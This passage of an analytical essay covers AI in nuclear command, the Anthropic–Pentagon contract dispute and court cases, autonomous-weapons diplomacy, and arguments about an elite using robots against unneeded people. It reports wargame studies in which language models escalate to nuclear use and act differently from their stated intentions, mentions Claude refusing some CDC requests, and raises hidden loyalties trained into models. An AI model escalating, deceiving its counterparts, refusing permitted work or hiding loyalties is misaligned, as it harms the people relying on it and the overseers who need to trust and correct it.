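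American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and AI could improve how they process and verify the data and present it to people, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he also quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who had told senators that March that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* said that AI was being integrated into these systems and that safeguards were missing.

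AI can affect a launch decision from outside the nuclear system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on Russian troop movements, and the summary might shape a briefing that reaches the president during an alert. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in such assessments, because leaders may otherwise not know that it has influenced their beliefs. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, some of it false. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, fake audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media faster than intelligence services could check it.

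### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals officer on board, recalled about forty years later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, happened to be travelling on B-59 and helped to calm him down, and the submarine surfaced.

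In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov gave a different account. He placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired close by, and the captain could easily have believed he was under attack. Soviet veterans have disagreed about whether a captain could use the torpedo without permission from Moscow. The popular version, in which three officers had to agree and Arkhipov cast the only vote against, goes beyond what Orlov described. Together, the accounts are good evidence that an exhausted captain with a nuclear weapon thought a war might have started, but weaker evidence that he was about to fire.

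Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported five American missiles. Sunlight on clouds had registered as rocket exhaust. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellites were new and that ground radars showed nothing.

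Nazir and Imtiaz overstate the danger when they write that retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had passed the warning on. Petrov couldn't launch anything, and his superiors would have seen that the radars still showed no missiles. In 2006 Russia's mission to the UN said that neither country would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source of data. Russia has an interest in making its old system look safe, although the American officers in 1979 did not rely on a single source. Still, Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack in 1983, and three weeks before the false alarm a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov stopped a dangerous error early, but others would have had several chances to stop it later.

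Petrov also considered how likely an attack was in the first place, which his sensors couldn't measure. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand per year. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 10 percent in a given week, while the chance of a false alarm that week was about 2 percent, an alarm would be real about 84 percent of the time. Software could include such estimates, but someone would have to supply them, and no data exist on how often nuclear powers attack each other.

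Nazir and Imtiaz rightly raise the problem of opacity. Petrov knew how his satellites worked and how they might fail. An official who sees a neural network's estimate that a launch is 94 percent probable, but can't find out why, has much less basis for judging whether it is wrong. Automation bias would make it even harder to disagree. The 1962 case also suggests that human control isn't a safeguard in itself, since the danger on B-59 came from the captain and a second person had to restrain him.

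### What Perimeter left to people

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they gave an order. Their engineers built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, so that the Soviet Union could still retaliate. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter's central function was to automatically pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it detected a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and couldn't reach the top leadership.

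Former Soviet officers and designers have described how the Perimeter system would work. Leaders would first switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the flashes, tremors and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system would test its links to the general staff. If the links were dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. People therefore had to act twice, once to switch Perimeter on and once to fire the command rockets. The designers also considered a version with nobody in the bunker, but the Soviet leadership rejected it.

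The Soviet retaliation system Perimeter may have made an accidental war less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it gave leaders a reason to wait. A leader who sees five missiles on a screen and expects to die in the attack has to launch immediately or lose the chance. If he knows that others will retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether anything explodes. This is a strong argument for a system that responds only to explosions, but it would not justify one that launched on a warning.

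Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. The American case for one is weaker than the Soviet case was, because the United States keeps submarines at sea that would very probably survive and has long had commanders in aircraft who could pass on orders if Washington were destroyed.

### Certain retaliation and false alarms

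An automatic response deters better than a human one when an enemy hopes to kill the people who would give the order, or doubts that they would give it. That doubt is reasonable, because retaliating would kill millions of people without bringing back the cities already lost. A machine would retaliate anyway. But it deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter largely secret. The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter's main purpose was to keep Soviet leaders calm, as Yarynich's argument suggests.

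Automation makes a country safer only if it lowers the yearly chance of an enemy attack by more than the yearly chance that it starts a war by mistake, assuming the two wars would be equally bad. If the chance of an attack is one in a thousand per year and an automatic system would halve it, the system would have to launch by mistake less than once in 2,000 years on average. American and Soviet or Russian warning systems produced at least four serious false alarms between 1979 and 1995. An automatic system that launched in response to even one of them would have far exceeded that limit.

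A machine that waited for both explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership would be much less likely to launch by mistake, because two things would have to go wrong together. But both could have the same cause. A cyberattack could fake the sensor readings and cut the links, and a single terrorist bomb in the capital could produce both signs. The officers in the bunker could ask whether one explosion looked like an American attack. An engineer who replaced them with a machine would have to anticipate that question and every other like it.

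States might also automate launches to support aggression. In the survey experiment *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attack if NATO countries came to its aid. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. If Russia handed the decision to a computer, its opponents might believe the threat and back down.

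*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier draft of the study, reports that automated threats were about 9 percentage points more effective against the MPs than explicit threats that left the decision to Vladimir Putin. The MPs did not find the automated threats significantly more credible, so it is unclear why they worked better. The draft concludes that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited. A real government would also wonder whether the computer existed and whether Putin could switch it off.

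### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials may ask a language model for advice on whether to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody has proposed letting one order a launch. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Their makers have since replaced all three with newer models.

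On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made it more severe than the player intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

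In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes in the disputed area. King's College London's announcement instead described this figure as the share of games with nuclear threats. In 76 percent of the games, a player reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear strike. Full nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2. No player chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

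GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing a model in a crisis without a deadline could therefore be very misleading about how it would behave when time was running out, as it usually is in a nuclear alert. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects.

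The rules also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more violent action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Making concessions therefore put a player at a disadvantage. A player lost some of its forces in a nuclear strike, but it had no voters or children to lose. This makes the models' refusal to concede less surprising. Payne adds that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

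League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame in which AI players could write their own moves and set their own aims. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the instruction or the freer format explains the difference from Payne's results.

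A much larger test found a far lower rate of nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers. The gap from Payne's 95 percent is partly because he counted games in which nuclear weapons were used, not individual decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and if each of two players had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on any turn, at least one would do so in about 48 percent of such games.

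The models in the same study were inconsistent. The researchers asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who switched between recommending a nuclear threat and recommending talks, given the same facts, would be little use to a president. However, Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare, and experts might disagree with one another just as often.

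*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested language models in a game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. When asked in English to advise a side that was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs and GPT-5.2 launched in all of them. Claude never launched when asked in Japanese. GPT-5.2 had chosen nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers when Jensen and colleagues tested it.

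*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, all escalated more in a dispute over Greenland when the prompt primed them for coercion. They escalated through steps such as economic pressure and hostile statements, not nuclear attacks. Across these studies, the instructions and scoring seem to affect the results at least as much as the choice of model. Certifying a model as safe for nuclear advice would therefore make little sense without testing it with the exact prompts, documents and time limits that officials would use.

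### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made a statement of this kind. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially admitted having nuclear weapons.

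The United States had already made broader written commitments in 2022. According to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, the Pentagon promised in that year's Nuclear Posture Review always to keep a human "in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France also pledged that year to keep human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover early warning and intelligence, which the Biden-Xi statement leaves out. But the pledge doesn't mention AI or define which actions are critical. Shanahan notes that American diplomats put similar wording into a draft of their 2023 declaration on military AI, but that the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

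Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. In 2023 members of both parties had proposed a stricter law, which would have denied funds for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass during that Congress.

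None of these commitments includes inspections, and software is much harder to count than missiles. They would also allow a leader to switch on a fully automatic system in a crisis and then claim that a human made the decision. That claim would fail under the definition of meaningful human control used earlier, because nobody could judge the particular attack or refuse to retaliate, but the governments haven't adopted that definition. They also haven't promised that more than one person will control a launch, so a president who acted alone on a false warning would still comply with the wording.

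The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Nazir and Imtiaz describe one possible safeguard, "default-to-delay", in which strange data would cause a warning system to slow the process down instead of speeding up the alert. Governments could also require that the person who checks a warning see the raw radar and satellite data as well as the software's output.

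A country can delay a launch decision much more safely if its weapons would survive an attack than if it has only a few vulnerable launchers. In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law requiring its forces to strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. The law doesn't specify whether officers or machines would launch the strike.

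## Who commands armed machines: governments, companies and treaties

Governments that make promises about nuclear launches hold the weapons themselves. They can count on much less control over armed machines, whose most important part may be software that a private company trains mainly for civilian customers and replaces every few months.

### Uranium and software

The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a bomb could take about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Producing either requires plants that are expensive and hard to hide. The US government made itself the sole owner of such material in 1946, and international inspectors now track it in nearly every country without nuclear weapons. Companies have always done much of the work of building nuclear arsenals. DuPont built the reactors that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and Lockheed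 Martin makes the missiles for American submarines. But the government owns the warheads, and a contractor that objects to a target can't disable them.

A trained AI model is a file that somebody can copy onto a few hard drives, but the chips and engineers needed to produce the best models are scarce, and private companies have most of them. A government can't easily keep the technology to itself, because the same model can sort intelligence reports and draft insurance letters. Models also soon fall behind newer ones, so an army that wants the best has to keep going back to the companies.

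A company can limit how an army uses its software in several ways. A contract can forbid certain uses, but the ban works only if the army complies or a court forces it to. Engineers can train a model to refuse certain requests, which works even if nobody at the company knows what the army is doing. If the company runs the software on its own computers, it can switch it off. If the army has its own copy, the company can do little except withhold the next version.

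Control of the internet service that armed drones rely on can give one person a great deal of power over how they are used. In September 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to the waters around Crimea so that explosive sea drones could attack Russia's fleet. He declined, and later said that his company would have been complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right about the risk of escalation, but Ukrainians could not vote him out if he was wrong.

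People who fear governments more than companies worry that a government could use its buying power, or its power to punish, to remove every limit a company has set, and then turn the software against its own citizens. In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking the kind of power Musk had, while Anthropic said it was trying to prevent this kind of abuse.

### The two uses that Anthropic ruled out

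American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's judgment in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, sets out the undisputed facts of the quarrel. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

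That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had never considered. American agencies, for example, have bought phone-location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. No team of analysts could read the movements of millions of people, but software could turn the same records into a file on each of them, perhaps without breaking any law.

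On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to the country and the second as essential to it.

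Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Much like General Xu in 1989, Anthropic had kept itself out of the operation, but others were ready to take its place. Hegseth had told its executives that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

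### What each side argued

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the president and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If so, it was a bad proposal, because an officer with drones approaching the base can't wait for a company's permission.

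Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Lawfare, the government also worried that the company had built undisclosed restrictions into its products to serve its own view of morality, and that these could endanger soldiers and civilians.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had not objected to the one Michael complained about, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The company also showed that it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter a model or shut it off after delivery, so the two limits existed only in the contract.

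These facts seriously weaken the claim that Anthropic had an operational veto. Michael had warned in a sworn statement that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped the point, and the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, although tests can miss a carefully hidden loyalty. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

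The Pentagon is right that no company should approve individual operations. But a company can reasonably set limits that both sides accept beforehand, because a government that dislikes them can buy elsewhere. Anthropic's executives were making surveillance policy because Congress hadn't. Nobody elected them, so the complaint about this is fair, and a law would be better than a clause in a contract. Without such a law, though, removing the clause leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the software.

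### Two laws and two judgments

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing that it had to bring two cases because Hegseth had labelled it a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

Anthropic won the California case on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that Congress had meant covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying they were "very close here". An official who feared sabotage would be very unlikely to do that. Lin blocked the designation and the wider ban, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

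Anthropic lost the other case four weeks later. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 supply chain law. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former service secretaries and Catholic theologians had filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority stressed the restrictions the company builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions, and that weighing such risks was up to the president and the secretary.

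The judges had shown their leanings at a hearing in May, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

The two courts were partly addressing different issues. Lin relied on the fact that Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, while the D.C. majority was concerned about behaviour already trained into it. Claude did refuse some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That seems a good reason to test a product before buying it, but a weak reason to treat its maker as a security threat.

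Military AI would refuse illegal orders only if engineers built it to do so. The D.C. ruling may discourage companies from adding this behaviour on their own initiative, because the government might exclude their products for it. If Congress required the behaviour, the Pentagon would have to accept it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues in its petition that the ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided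 on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, and Lin's judgment blocks the wider ban.

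### How many divisions does a company have?

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti argues that the owners of AI companies couldn't stop a state from expropriating them. He asks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "How many divisions does he have?", echoing a remark about the Pope attributed to Stalin. Borretti reasons that because states don't let corporations own nuclear weapons or fighter jets, they won't let them have autonomous weapons either.

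He isn't quite right about the jets. Top Aces, a Canadian company, owns F-16s that it flies as the enemy in air force training, though they carry no live weapons and fly under government licence. The East India Company is a more serious counterexample. In the early nineteenth century it had a private army of about 200,000 men. Britain took over its army and territory after the rebellion of 1857, but by then the company had governed much of India for a century.

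The events of 2026 mostly support Borretti. The government could exclude Anthropic from the military supply chain, and only the courts protected the company, so a ruler who ignored them could have gone much further.

A company with no soldiers can still hold military power if the state's forces run on its software. Musk had no soldiers near Crimea but still decided whether an attack could go ahead. A company chief who had secretly programmed a country's drones to obey his or her orders might control a large force without owning it. A state that seized a company would get its files and computers, but not necessarily the willing help of the engineers who make the next version.

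A state can guard against this by buying from several suppliers and keeping its own copies of the software. The United States already does both, so Borretti's reply is strongest there. It is much weaker for a country like Ukraine, which depended on one foreign network and could not expropriate its owner.

### What American policy requires

The United States doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot. Depending on the weapon and the situation, a commander may only need to approve an attack on a type of target in a given area.

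The military also has to test such weapons under realistic conditions, check that they are lawful and train the people who use them. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before development and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. A swarm would normally need both approvals if it chose which soldiers to kill, but not if operators picked each target.

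All of this is internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, though he must report the change. This is why the argument over "lawful" uses mattered. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. If he later abolished the senior reviews, a supplier with that standard contract would have no grounds to object, whereas Anthropic's clause would still have applied.

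### A night in Geneva

States have been discussing international rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Their conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to settle whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

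Most governments there thought that the laws of war, written without automated targeting in mind, were no longer enough. According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to negotiate a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections.

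Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions on its wording. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, they were offering "an instrument" with some binding and some non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still committed states to "negotiate" this instrument and to include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the text by half past three.

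The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward". Løvold, who wants binding rules, thinks it gives Russia and the United States a veto over everything that follows. His view is more convincing, because the conference didn't settle the main dispute, which was whether there will be a treaty at all. Still, the experts could produce a text that other states later adopt elsewhere.

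Governments have negotiated weapons bans after giving up on consensus, including one on landmines in 1997 and one on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but the landmine treaty still led most of the world to stop using and trading mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they thought they might need mines themselves. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be under similar pressure from the start. Its members would also have to trust that a rival hadn't removed a human veto with a software update, which would be harder to detect than mines.

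### What Trump and Xi may have agreed

Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen the same month. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed that military decisions made with AI should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

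The leaders quite possibly said what Bessent reported, but his statement is one government's account of a conversation, and nobody can hold either side to it as they could to a published text.

Even if signed, Bessent's wording would leave a lot open. It covers far more decisions than the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it requires less human control over each one. A captain who approves a bombing after glancing at a photograph and a general who switched the system on that morning are both involved in the decision, but neither exercises meaningful human control over it.

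### Rules for war and force at home

A ruler who sent machines against a crowd in his own capital would probably break none of these rules on autonomous weapons. An amendment that most members have accepted extends the convention the Geneva delegates were working under to civil wars, but it excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A future protocol might therefore protect rebels who held a town against the army, but it would not protect unarmed protesters in a square. Bessent spoke of military decisions, which leaves out the police. Directive 3000.09 applies to the Pentagon, so it doesn't bind a city police force or Department of Homeland Security border agents.

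Weapons law has long had a gap between the rules for armies and the rules for police. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds. One reason is that soldiers who see a gas cloud may assume it is something deadlier and reply in kind. Similar reasoning could easily lead to a treaty that bans a type of armed robot from the battlefield but lets police use it.

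Human rights law applies within a country's own borders, and it restricts killing more tightly than the laws of war do. Under United Nations principles from 1990, police may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A machine that shot people for crossing a line would clearly violate that standard. But the principles aren't a treaty, and in practice their enforcement depends on the country's own prosecutors and judges. That may be enough in a democracy, but a ruler who has already replaced the judges can ignore the principles.

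Another barrier in American law is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally bars the armed forces from enforcing the law, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send them in to put down unrest. Congress wrote both acts with soldiers in mind, and a president who invoked the Insurrection Act could presumably send the army's robots as well as its troops. Anthropic's clause against mass surveillance of Americans was unusual because it limited how the Pentagon could use AI on the country's own population, but it covered only one company's product and wouldn't have kept armed robots off the streets.

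Local politics can sometimes have more influence over armed machines. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use lethal robots, then reversed their decision after residents protested. The supervisors had a say only because California law requires local officials to approve such equipment.

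## The argument that an elite would use force against people it does not need

Residents of San Francisco could change their supervisors' minds about lethal robots because the supervisors needed their votes. Some writers expect this kind of pressure to stop working if machines do all the work and all the guarding. They argue that a small group that controlled the machines would have no reason to share with everyone else, and nobody could force it to.

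The argument contains three claims that people often treat as one: that the elite would guard its resources by force, that it would let others go without, and that it would kill them. Suppose one family owns all the farmland in a valley, along with the robots that work it. The family guards its resources if the robots turn back anyone who climbs the fence. It lets its neighbours go without if they have no other food and it won't share. It kills them if it sends the robots to shoot them. Many landowners turn back trespassers, but very few would have their neighbours shot.

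When people starve, neglect and killing can be hard to distinguish. Mass killing here means the intentional killing of a large number of non-combatants, including by deliberate starvation. The family could commit it without using weapons, by fencing off the only well so that the people who depend on it die. If the family instead grew less grain to make room for solar panels, and bread became too expensive in a distant city, people there might starve although nobody had meant to kill them.

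### How the idea developed

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought an early version of this argument to a wide audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had come across a troubling passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the passage's scenario, machines can do everything better than people and a tiny elite controls them, which makes everyone else "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until they died out, and a soft-hearted one might keep them fed, occupied and unfree. Joy did not know who had written the passage when he first read it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends, and Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

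Kaczynski gives no reason in this passage to expect a ruthless elite rather than a soft-hearted one. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose scenario does not depend on anyone being ruthless. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and using the revenue to support people.

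In *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay for the magazine *Jacobin*, the writer Peter Frase tried to explain why an elite might kill people it no longer needs. He described four societies that no longer need human labour, which differ in whether they are equal and whether resources are plentiful. He called the unequal society with scarce resources "exterminism", a word he took from the historian E. P. Thompson. In this society, the rich first try to buy off the poor, but each payment encourages bigger demands. The rich then retreat behind walls guarded by drones and private soldiers. Finally, they kill the poor because the crowd outside might one day break in. Frase described his four societies as simplified types and said real ones would fall somewhere in between.

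He expanded the essay into a book in 2016. In a review of the book, Szetela quotes Frase's view that the poor in such a world are "merely a danger and an inconvenience". According to a review in Commonweal, Frase predicts that systematic killing could follow if food or water ran short in a very unequal society, and that malign neglect would be almost certain.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on LessWrong, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest rather than his kindness. It argues that capital has always multiplied labour and produced nothing without it, so the owners of capital have needed workers. AI that replaced workers would end this dependence. If 10,000 people owned all the AI and robots, they could trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would have no effect, and robot soldiers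 would not change sides.

Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, gives the fullest academic version of this argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He points out that even a feudal lord lived among people he needed, such as a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. A family with enough robots could do without such people. If the family owned a car factory, it could convert the factory to make household robots, have the robots grow its food and build its houses, and stop selling anything. The state would then have no transactions to tax, just when millions of unemployed people needed support. Carvalho expects such families to lose any sense of a shared identity with the rest of the country, and he sees no incentive for them to pay for a basic income. In the worst case, most people would be "left for dead, or worse". He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome,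 and thinks a society would drift into it gradually, without anyone planning it.

### The premises of the domestic version

Within one country, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Labour is unneeded.
2. The group can suppress any revolt.
3. Other people's consumption costs the group something.
4. Nothing else restrains the group.

If all four premises hold, the group loses something by sharing and nothing by refusing, so a selfish group would stop sharing. It would also have to guard its property, because hungry people would try to take food. The premises don't imply that the group would kill anyone, because that would also require killing people to take fewer resources or be safer than ignoring them.

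Refusing to trade wouldn't by itself starve anyone either. If 10,000 people with robots moved to an island and never bought anything from the rest of humanity again, the other eight billion would still have their farms, factories and skills, and could go on working for one another. They would go hungry only if the robots' owners also held the land, fuel and water, or outbid everyone else for them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a comment on *The benevolence of the butcher*, writing that the owners would have to steal or own all the natural resources, because otherwise the rest of the world would build its own AI later. So whether neglect would starve people depends heavily on whether the owners first take or guard what those people need.

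#### Labour is unneeded

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) starts from AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. It explains that this would concentrate wealth because a few people can own most of the machines, whereas nobody can have more than one brain. It also warns that machines may take longer to replace people in manual work than in mental work. An elite with advanced software but few robots would still need farm workers, miners and electricians, who could strike.

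*The benevolence of the butcher* considers the option of building AI but deliberately not building capable robots. It doubts that a society that had failed to hold back AI would hold back robotics, and says it would be ironic if automation sent people back to the fields and mines to stay relevant.

An elite might value people for something other than useful work. Frase suggests the rich could hire human servants as a sign of status. But only a small part of humanity could make a living this way, and their jobs would depend on fashion. Carvalho expects the elite to value ordinary people as customers only until their savings run out.

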